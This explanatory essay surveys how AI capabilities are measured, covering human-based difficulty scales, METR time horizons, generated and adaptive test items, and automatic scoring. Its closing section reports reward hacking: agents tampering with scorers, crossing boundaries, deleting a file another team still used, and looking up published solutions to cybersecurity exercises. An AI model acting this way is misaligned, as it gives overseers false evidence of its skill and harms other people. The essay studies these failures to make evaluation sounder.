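Romero and colleagues answer the complaint that the method is circular by noting that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure people's feet, or anything else. This is a good defence of using people as the unit, but it doesn't justify using a language model to estimate the human average. A language model also rated the items, and the finished scale is meant to measure language models, so a shared blind spot could affect every stage. Real answers from a few hundred people in the countries where the estimates failed would be more convincing than a sixth model.

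### A different base for each ability

Romero and colleagues used the world estimates to test whether each ADeLe level is ten times rarer than the last. For each ability, they took the items that demanded it more than any other ability, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line to these averages. A slope of 1 would mean a base of 10, as in the original rule.

| Ability | Estimated base | Drop in the share of solvers from level 1 to level 4 |
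|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 1,000 times |
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | about 32 times |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | about 27 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 5 times |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | about 4 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2 times |

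If these figures are roughly right, the levels are not comparable across abilities. In comprehension, three-quarters of the people who could solve a level 1 item would fail one at level 4, while in attention nearly all of them would. A profile that shows a model at level 4 in both abilities would therefore be misleading.

The individual bases are much less certain than the general conclusion. Each line is fitted to at most five points, some of which average only a few items. For atypicality, the line explains only 12 per cent of the variation. Mind modelling had a negative slope, which would mean that people found harder items easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few examples at levels 3 and 4. Excluding every question with a picture may also have removed most of the difficult spatial problems.

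A stranger problem is how the paper interprets the bases. It explains the steep scale for volume by saying that longer material is a steep barrier "for a transformer model", the type of network behind today's language models. But the scale is supposed to show what is hard for people. Reading a long document may well be hard for both, but the explanation confuses the models being measured with the people used to set the unit.

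Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. From their fitted lines, they estimate that about one person in 7,000 could solve a typical level 5 knowledge item, compared with one in 33 for comprehension. A model at level 5 on both original scales would therefore be placed much higher in knowledge than in comprehension after rescaling.

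The finding fits the common impression that language models know more than almost anyone. But rescaling raises attention and volume even more than knowledge. After rescaling, a model at level 5 in knowledge would have knowledge as its highest score only if it started below about 3.4 in attention and 3.3 in volume. The conclusion depends on the lines for attention and volume as well as the models' scores.

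### Hours of human work

The time horizon of METR, the evaluation organisation, avoids the need to estimate all of humanity by using working time as the unit. It also measures something close to ADeLe's volume scale, as the ADeLe Team points out, except that METR tries to time people where ADeLe applies a rubric. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which works like this:

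1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks are in software.
2. Have the AI system attempt every task.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Read off the time at which the chance is 50 per cent.

Suppose a system has a horizon of four hours at a 50 per cent success rate, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 each time the task doubles in length. It will succeed at 73 per cent of two-hour tasks and 27 per cent of eight-hour tasks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, which a user might prefer, its horizon is only about an hour and a half. These times are how long the tasks take humans, and the machine may finish them in a few minutes.

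METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Romero and colleagues cite from METR's original paper.

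The full title of the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", partly because the tests run out of tasks that are hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a system passes nearly every task, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few of the longest tasks and that their human times are more often guessed than measured. Paying experts to spend weeks on a task just to time it is expensive.

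METR's November update added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that software can't score. Software can check whether a program works, but not whether a research idea is good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show progress, but they depend on human judges and aren't measured in hours. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

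The human hour is an uncertain unit even where the answers are easy to check. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about 4 or 23.

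The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This is expected, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

The time a task takes a human also depends on who does it and what tools they have. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a set of unusual machine-learning problems, takes as its reference a median AI researcher without AI assistance. It notes that METR's testers are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and that they could use a language model on some tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, which shortens the tasks and lowers every horizon. If testers always used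 current tools, the measured time for the same task would fall as the machines improved. WeirdML's human times are themselves estimates by language models, a shortcut Romero and colleagues also take, and there is nothing to check WeirdML's estimates against.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people do not always add equal difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI systems performed on 228 tasks, without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends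 publishing the horizon together with plots that show how well human time predicts failure.

The largest dispute is about how far the horizon applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable results, and much paid work has neither. A horizon of a week is good evidence that a system can finish week-long software tasks of that kind,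 but much weaker evidence that it could replace an employee for a week.

### Scores with a human at the top

Three other schemes split intelligence into several abilities, as ADeLe does, but use people differently.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, weights them equally and gives the total score as a percentage. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, from March 2026, has its own list of abilities and proposes comparing a system's results with the distribution of adults' results on the same tasks. The AI capability indicators published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2025 rate AI as a whole on several five-level scales, with full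 human equivalence at the top.

| Scheme | Human reference | Who assigns the score | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Researchers, from test results | The total hides gaps and cannot go above 100 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The spread of adult results | Testers, from results on each ability | No common scale of difficulty across abilities |
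| OECD indicators | Human equivalence at the top level | Experts, by judgement | The levels don't come directly from test results |

The ADeLe Team considers DeepMind's framework better grounded than Hendrycks's score, but objects that neither places tasks and systems on the same general scales. Neither can therefore explain or predict much about a system's performance on a new task. A user who knows that a system scores 80 per cent for reasoning can't tell whether it can handle a particular legal argument unless somebody has rated the argument on the same scale. The objection is fair, though the ADeLe Team is promoting a rival product. The team also calls the OECD's use of expert judgement a simpler approach that can complement its own, especially for policymakers.

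Hendrycks's percentage has a further problem because it adds the abilities together. A system that scores 90 per cent on all ten abilities gets a total of 90, and so does one with full marks on nine and zero on the tenth, even if the tenth is storing new memories and the system forgets every conversation. The two systems would suit very different jobs. Most people will quote the total, although the ten separate scores show the difference.

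The OECD's top level and Hendrycks's 100 per cent, like the top score on ARC-AGI-3, are set at human performance. This is reasonable for testing whether machines have caught up with people, but scores cannot show any progress beyond that point.

### Horses, horsepower and level 9.9

A scale can use humans as its unit without stopping at human level. Romero and colleagues compare their scales with horsepower, which James Watt introduced to describe steam engines. A car can have 200 horsepower although no horse does, and engineers use the same unit for a mill or a light bulb. On this view, people supply a familiar reference point, and the scale can extend indefinitely beyond it.

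A unit is not automatically a ceiling, but horsepower works beyond horses for reasons that don't carry over easily to scales based on humans. Watt fixed one horsepower as lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute, so nobody needed a horse to measure an engine after that. Power also adds up, so 200 horses pulling together do about 200 times the work of one. Problem-solving ability doesn't add up this way, since putting 200 people together isn't enough to solve an olympiad problem that none of them can solve alone.

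Working time is easier to add up across people. A 2,000-hour project may take one person a year or twelve people a month, so the time horizon can go well past what anyone could do alone in a day. But a forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, and a horizon of one 40-hour week that doubled every 3.6 months would pass that in a little over three years. Longer tasks could still be measured in principle as the work of teams, but nobody would time them. A task that people could never finish, however long they had, has no human completion time.

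The ADeLe levels reach their limit in a different way, because they depend on how many people there are. With a base of 10, an item that exactly one person in 8 billion can solve is at this level:

L = −log₁₀(1 / 8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9

Only one person in 100 billion could solve an item at level 11, and there aren't that many people. This limit depends on the base estimated for each ability. By the same formula, it is about level 6.6 for volume (base 32) and about level 14 for knowledge (base 5.1).

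Human data run out well below level 9.9. PISA tested at most about 450,000 pupils, so a question that only one of them solved would be at level 5.7 in that sample. ReliabilityBench tested 189 people, so it can't distinguish levels above 2.3. People at levels between 5.7 and 9.9 probably exist, but no test has identified them.

A tester who wants levels above 9.9 therefore needs another measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a proof or the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Human performance could still set the size of the unit on the lower part of the scale, as a horse did for Watt's horsepower. But the tester would need a theory of difficulty to show that a step from 11 to 12 is as large as one from 3 to 4. Without one, a level of 12 would be only a higher score, like extra points in Pac-Man.

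## Generating and choosing test items by machine

A scale that goes beyond human ability needs a source of items for its upper levels. If only one person in 10,000 can solve a certain kind of problem, few people can write new problems of that kind or check the answers.

### Producing, solving and verifying

Hernández-Orallo distinguishes three kinds of effort in a test: producing an item, solving it and verifying the answer. Any of them can be the hardest. Producing and verifying, like solving, may take intelligence, which the tester has to get from someone or something. Testers who think only about solving run into this difficulty, which he calls the cognitive-judge problem.

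| Task | Producing the item | Solving it | Verifying the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Hard, since somebody has to think of the conjecture | Hard | Easier, since it only means checking the steps |
| Escape from a small but difficult maze | Hard | Hard | Trivial, since the robot is either out or not |
| Translate a passage of poetry | Easy, since the passage already exists | Hard | Hard, since no formula can rank the possible translations |

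Verifying an answer can even be harder than finding it. A driver may guess the best route across a city immediately, but confirming that it is the best means comparing it with many others. Verification is trivial when a tester puts an agent in a random world of blocks and only has to check whether it is still there after 1,000 steps.

People run short of hard items because their own abilities limit what they can produce and verify. In 2020, Hernández-Orallo asked whether anyone could still think of a chess position that a computer couldn't find a way out of. Test designers have since turned to experts. *UQ* (2025), a test made of unsolved questions, lists FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA among the benchmarks that experts made artificially difficult after models scored nearly full marks on older ones. Experts can produce harder items, but only up to the limit of what the best of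 them can do, and they are scarce and work slowly.

### Items from a program

Procedural generation replaces the item writer with a program that makes random choices within limits set by a few parameters. Such a program can often produce an item that it couldn't solve. For example, a program can multiply the prime numbers 89 and 97, then generate a question about which two whole numbers above 1 have the product 8,633. Using longer primes makes the question much harder to answer but only slightly harder to produce.

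*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 task generators, each with a program that checks the answers. Some parameters, such as the number of points in a network or the length of a word, change the difficulty, while others change only names and wording. From the easy to the hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 72 percentage points on tasks about computer code, 34 on networks and 26 on algorithms.

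A more recent generator makes puzzles from Petri nets, diagrams engineers use to model things like production lines. A net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that take tokens from some places and put them in others. In one kind of puzzle, the solver counts how many arrangements of tokens the net can reach within a certain number of moves. If place A starts with two tokens and the only transition moves one token from A to B, the net can reach three arrangements within two moves: both tokens in A, one in each place, or both in B. In a larger net, the number grows very quickly.

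For most of the tasks, the generator first builds a core that determines the answer, then adds paths and loops that don't change the answer. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) checked every item independently and tested 1,600 items at each of three levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models, all at high or very high reasoning effort. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

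| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.3 | 80.9 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8 | 74.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.8 | 34.0 | 27.3 |

The top four models score almost the same on the easy items, but on the hard ones their scores differ by up to 36 points and their ranking changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks first on the easy items and fourth on the hard ones.

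Harder items also made the models' abilities look less like a single ability. The first principal component explained 92 per cent of the variance between models on the easy items and 79 per cent on the hard ones. Part of this drop may be noise, because many of the weaker models scored close to chance on the hard items. Even so, the result suggests that the size of a general factor depends on how hard the items are, as well as on which models take the test.

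Generators can supply unlimited items, and a model can't have memorised the answer to an item that didn't exist during its training. But developers can also train models on items from the same generators. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on the algorithm tasks, and its score on the algebra tasks rose from 24 to 53 per cent. This suggests that the model learned something useful, although training on algebra or on games slightly lowered scores on ARC-style puzzles. Fresh items rule out memorised answers, but a model may still pass with only a narrow skill, like the Perl program that passed IQ tests in 2003 without needing to have seen the questions before.

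A generator may also leave clues to the answer. If nets that can get stuck tended to have fewer tokens, a model could do well by counting tokens. Koussios and colleagues looked for such clues by training a simple statistical model on counts of places, tokens and connections. It did not beat a trivial baseline by more than 4 percentage points on any task. This rules out the crudest clues, though a language model could find subtler ones.

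### Parameters that don't track difficulty

Raising a parameter may make an item longer without making it harder in the intended way. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built generators whose parameters were supposed to add only tedium. In one task, the model counts how often certain words occur in a passage. With five attempts at each item, GPT-4o solved every item with one word to count and a short passage, but only 30 per cent of those with six words to count and a longer passage. OpenAI's o1 solved 95 per cent of the six-word items, but fell below 40 per cent on passages of 2,000 words or more.

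A small error rate at each step can explain such a decline. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). A falling curve may therefore measure how reliably a system repeats a step it can already do, which is closer to what ADeLe's volume scale measures than to reasoning.

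Making a problem easier can lower a model's score. In a well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving this takes some ingenuity. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so all the chameleons can become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. The models they tested did well on the original versions of 97 such puzzles but poorly on the trivial versions. The models did better when the trivial puzzles had a new setting, such as football fans who change teams, so they had probably been repeating memorised solutions.

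*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a puzzle called Solo, GPT-5 solved all five trivial items, none of the five easy ones, all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. Five items per level is a very small sample, but a model that could solve 90 per cent of the easy items would fail all five only once in 100,000 tries. GPT-5 wrote less on the easy items than at any other level, so it may have answered them too hastily.

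The same change can affect two models differently. When Koussios and colleagues added irrelevant structure to the nets, Gemini 3.8 Flash became much worse at telling whether a net could get stuck, while GPT-5.6 Sol was far less affected. On another task, the additions affected Gemini less, so no single ranking of these items by difficulty can be right for both models.

Each generator also has its own difficulty scale. *Reasoning Core* (2026) gives all its generators a single "difficulty knob", which controls proof depth in one task and plan length in another, so the same setting is not necessarily equally hard in both. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, more cautiously describes its 15 levels as increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty.

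One solution is to set a generator's parameters according to how often a model solves the items. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adjusted generators for 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean until one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75 per cent of the easy items, 50 per cent of the medium ones and 25 per cent of the hard ones. In 7 of the 15 types, the hard items were no larger than the easy ones. For example, one type asks for the Korean word for a relative at the end of a chain of family relations. The chain had four or five steps in the easy items and only two or three in the hard ones, yet accuracy fell from 77 to 31 per cent, because the hard items contained far more irrelevant conversation and finer distinctions between words.

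The difficulty levels carried over fairly well to other models. Across 12 models and 25 tasks, scores fell from easy to hard in 85 per cent of cases. When Choi and colleagues generated new items for some of the tasks, 20 of 24 sets stayed within the intended range of difficulty, and the other four missed it by at most 7 points. However, "hard" now means hard for Gemini 3 Flash, so the tester's common scale depends on another system. A purely mathematical measure such as program length would have avoided this dependence.

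Language models can also write test items, but they are poor at estimating how hard those items are. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty ratings for reading and writing questions with the questions' known difficulty. The best agreement was only 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

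*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a way to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty without relying on such ratings. A language model rewrites items from either side of a gap, and a second model checks that the new versions are valid. Several other models of known ability then attempt them, and the results show whether the difficulty is right. If it isn't, the process repeats.

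### Choosing the most informative item

With a large supply of items, a tester has to decide which ones to use. Adaptive testing, which psychologists developed for human exams, chooses each item in light of the answers so far. It relies on item response theory to put items and test-takers on one scale. The information that an item provides about ability is:

information = α² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the test-taker's chance of success, and α is the item's slope, or how sharply success depends on ability. For a given slope, p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50 per cent, where it equals 0.25. At 90 per cent it is 0.09, and at 99 per cent it is about 0.01. The tester therefore learns little from an item that the test-taker is almost certain to get right.

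The standard error of the ability estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If every item has a slope of 1, reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 16 items when the system has a 50 per cent chance of success on each, about 45 when the chance is 90 per cent, and about 400 when it is 99 per cent.

An adaptive test works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess of the system's ability.
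2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Raise the estimate if the answer is right, lower it if the answer is wrong, and choose again.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow six language models during their training. They estimated the difficulty and slope of each item from the results of 102 other models. To check the scores, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. They also measured how much the scores jumped about from one stage of training to the next. Lower is better in every column:

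| Items per benchmark | Rank error, random items | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random items | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptive items predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random ones, and with less fluctuation. Choosing the items accounted for only part of the improvement. With 10 random items, replacing the percentage of correct answers with an ability estimate cut the rank error from 20.0 to 14.1, which was more than half of the total improvement. The choice of items did more to reduce fluctuation.

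The method also avoided items with wrong answer keys, because strong models do no better than weak ones on them, so these items have low slopes. Random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while adaptive sets contained 0.01.

The reduction in test length from an adaptive test can overstate the benefit of choosing items adaptively. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive medical test needed an average of 58 of its 2,815 items to reach a reliability of 0.90, a reduction of 98 per cent. But randomly chosen items reached the same reliability after 89, a reduction of 97 per cent, so most of the reduction came from stopping once the estimate was precise enough.

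*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote, extends the method to graded scores, such as the quality of a translation. The study ranked models by testing close rivals on more items and stopping early on models whose scores clearly differed. With 2 per cent of the items, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with those from the full tests, so roughly seven in eight pairs of models were in the right order. Among pairs ranked with high confidence, 99 per cent were in the right order. The 2 per cent excludes the initial runs of many models on every item, so the method reduces the total amount of testing only after about 70 further evaluations.

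Adaptive testing also depends on that earlier data being suitable for new models. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) adds that adaptively chosen questions may not represent the whole benchmark. A medical test that keeps choosing informative questions could end up with many on drug doses and none on surgery.

Adaptive testing doesn't solve the shortage of hard items either. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that none of the 102 models solved receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach these items, and their difficulty scores won't show which are harder. A generator could supply more items, but somebody would still have to establish how hard they are.

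### Turing testing and adversarial testing

Hernández-Orallo's two schemes from 2020 go further than adaptive testing because the tester learns. In Turing testing, a machine judge has to tell an imitator from a real reference. The imitator may also learn from the results, so that it and the judge improve by competing with each other.

An imitation test could use a program or an animal as the reference instead of a human. A judge would try to tell two game-playing programs apart, or a program from an animal, and its success rate would show how different their behaviour is. Hernández-Orallo suggests using such comparisons to group systems by similarity. This seems a better use of imitation tests than measuring intelligence, since a machine can differ from the reference by outperforming it.

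Adversarial testing uses no reference, and the tester looks for informative problems. Hernández-Orallo's example is planning routes for several agents at once. A program can score each plan by how close it comes to the best possible one, then learn to generate harder maps. The anytime test of 2010 was an early version that adjusted complexity by a fixed rule. Both rely on a scale of difficulty, so they are open to every problem that can affect a generator's parameters.

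An adversarial tester should choose items that distinguish between systems. Making systems fail is easy but nearly useless. Suppose two systems have abilities of 3 and 4. On items of difficulty 10, both will fail more than 99 per cent of the time, so the tester can hardly distinguish them. On items of difficulty 3.5, they will succeed about 38 and 62 per cent of the time, respectively.

Building a test from one model's failures can also make comparisons unfair to that model, for the same reason as ADeLe's 75 per cent cutoff. For a benchmark called Adversarial NLI, people write questions that are easy for them but fool a particular model. These questions help find the model's weaknesses, but the percentage it gets wrong mostly reflects how the writers chose them.

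Some failures are very informative, however. Hernández-Orallo says testers should look for surprising results, such as a system failing an item it should have found easy. The trivial chameleon puzzle is an example, because failing it suggests that success on the original came from memory. An adaptive test that keeps to items with a 50 per cent chance of success would never include it. A tester who wants to check the difficulty scale, and not just find a system's place on it, has to include some items that look too easy.

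### How capable the tester has to be

Hernández-Orallo thinks the tester doesn't have to be more capable than the system it tests. People can recognise a good musician without being able to play, and a program can generate problems at random. The Petri-net generator is far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every way, but it can test the model because each item comes with its answer or an exact procedure can calculate the answer.

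*Ask-E* (2026) notes that a language model that writes both the questions and the answers for a test normally has to be more capable than the model it tests. Ask-E reverses the roles by testing how well a stronger model can write questions that match a weaker model's level. The weaker model only has to answer them, and its success rate shows whether they were at the right level. A weak system can therefore help to test a strong one, but only on this skill.

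*UQ* consists entirely of unsolved questions, so it has no answer key. The items are easy to produce because people have already asked the questions, and almost all the tester's effort goes into verifying answers. A validator built from language models accepted answers to 144 of the 500 questions. Human experts had time to check 91 of these and accepted 10. The checked sample leans towards wrong answers, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, but the validator had still approved dozens of answers that the experts rejected.

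## Scoring answers by machine

UQ needed human experts because it has no answer key. When a tester has a key, or some other way to recognise success, software can score the answers. Six methods are common, and each limits what a test can include.

| Method | What it checks | What it misses | Main cost | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The chosen option matches the key | Lucky guesses and answers found by elimination | Writing plausible wrong options | Anything the system has to produce itself, such as an essay |
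| Exact match | The final answer is identical to the key | Correct answers in a different form | A key with one agreed form | Questions with several valid answers |
| Executable tests | A program gives the right results on chosen inputs | Other inputs, readability, documentation | Writing tests for every task | Work that a computer can't run |
| Outcome in the world or a simulator | The final state meets the goal | Luck and side effects | Building the simulator, or waiting for the outcome | Goals without a measurable end state |
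| Formal proof checking | Every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps | Whether the formal statement means what the tester intended | Translating the problem into a formal language | Nearly everything outside mathematics and precisely specified software |
| Judge model | Whatever the instructions describe | Errors that the judge model can't recognise | Computing time, plus human checks of the judge | In principle nothing, in practice tasks too hard for the judge |

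### Guesses and fixed answers

On a four-option question, a system that guesses blindly will be right a quarter of the time. Its score is therefore:

score = share known + (1 − share known) × 1/4

If a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, a score of 70 per cent implies that the system answered (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60 per cent of the questions without guessing. Out of 100 questions, it guessed on the other 40 and got 10 of those right.

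This correction works only if every other answer is a blind guess. If the system can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, half of its guesses will be right, and a score of 70 per cent means that it knew only 40 per cent of the answers. Language models can often do better than blind guessing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks when shown only the options. The right correction then differs between models and can't be worked out from their scores.

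Exact match removes the multiple-choice options, but a strict comparison will mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2". A program can convert fractions to decimals, but it can't account for every way of phrasing an answer. *Answer Matching* suggests letting the system answer freely and using a second model only to decide whether the response means the same as the key. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple choice did, and it significantly changed the ranking of several models. The method still needs a key, so it can't score a poem or a business plan.

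### Code that passes the tests

Executable tests can accept many different correct answers because they run a program instead of comparing its text with a key. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with human review of the same code to find out what the tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the tests and passed them in 38 per cent of its attempts, but METR's staff examined 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use.

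Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which these projects require, three had poor documentation, and one didn't carry out its main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample is tiny and both projects have unusually high standards, so the result of none out of 15 would probably not hold for software in general.

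A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four developers who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The developers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

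METR used this figure to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. If they accepted 34 per cent of a model's changes, METR counted this as 50 per cent, since 34 is half of 68. With this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that the projects would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. The tests seem to fail few valid solutions. The reviewers also looked at failed changes for 27 of the problems, and found a valid solution for only one.

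The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these percentages don't describe current models. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the faults, but a higher score on the same tests wouldn't show whether the faults had been fixed, because the tests don't check for most of them.

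### Outcomes and proofs

Outcomes are often simple to check. A chess program, for example, has either won or not. Running the test many times reduces the effect of luck, but the check can still miss side effects every time. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. A program that measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

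Real outcomes can also take too long to arrive. If a tester has to wait five years to see whether cancer diagnoses were right, the system may no longer be in use by the time it is scored. A simulator avoids the wait, but a system may then succeed by exploiting something that is true only in the simulator.

A formal proof checker comes closest to removing doubt about the answer. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, however long or unfamiliar the argument, so it can verify proofs that no person could have found. The remaining risk is that the tester translates the problem into the wrong formal statement. For example, a tester who wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers might mistakenly write "for every number there is a larger number", and the checker would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with primes.

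Most written mathematics is not in a formal language, so testers often use judge models to grade it. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single judge model with general instructions agreed poorly with human markers. The researchers replaced it with five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 score of 0.93 against the human marks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judges' positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives they find. The test used only 80 development examples, the kind researchers look at while building a system, so accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

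### Cheating on an automatic score

When a program scores the answers, a system can pass by meeting the program's criteria without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times and counts instances of tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

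Cheating rates varied widely in early December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and says that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent solves 50 out of 100 tasks without ever cheating, while another solves 40 honestly and passes 20 more by cheating. An automatic scorer that doesn't detect the cheating will rank the second agent higher, 60 to 50. Testers can't correct the scores by subtracting Gray Swan's rates, because those rates depend on the scenarios, and an agent that cheats on a task may still fail it.

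*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect of cheating on a benchmark. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises and passed 41.5 per cent of them on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. More than a third of the passes therefore involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate without cheating.

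"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this, since the basic instructions gave the models a web search tool and didn't forbid them to search for solutions. The score was still wrong as a measure of skill. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Detecting the cheating required a judge model, a program that searched for suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer for disputed cases, so the corrected score was no longer fully automatic.

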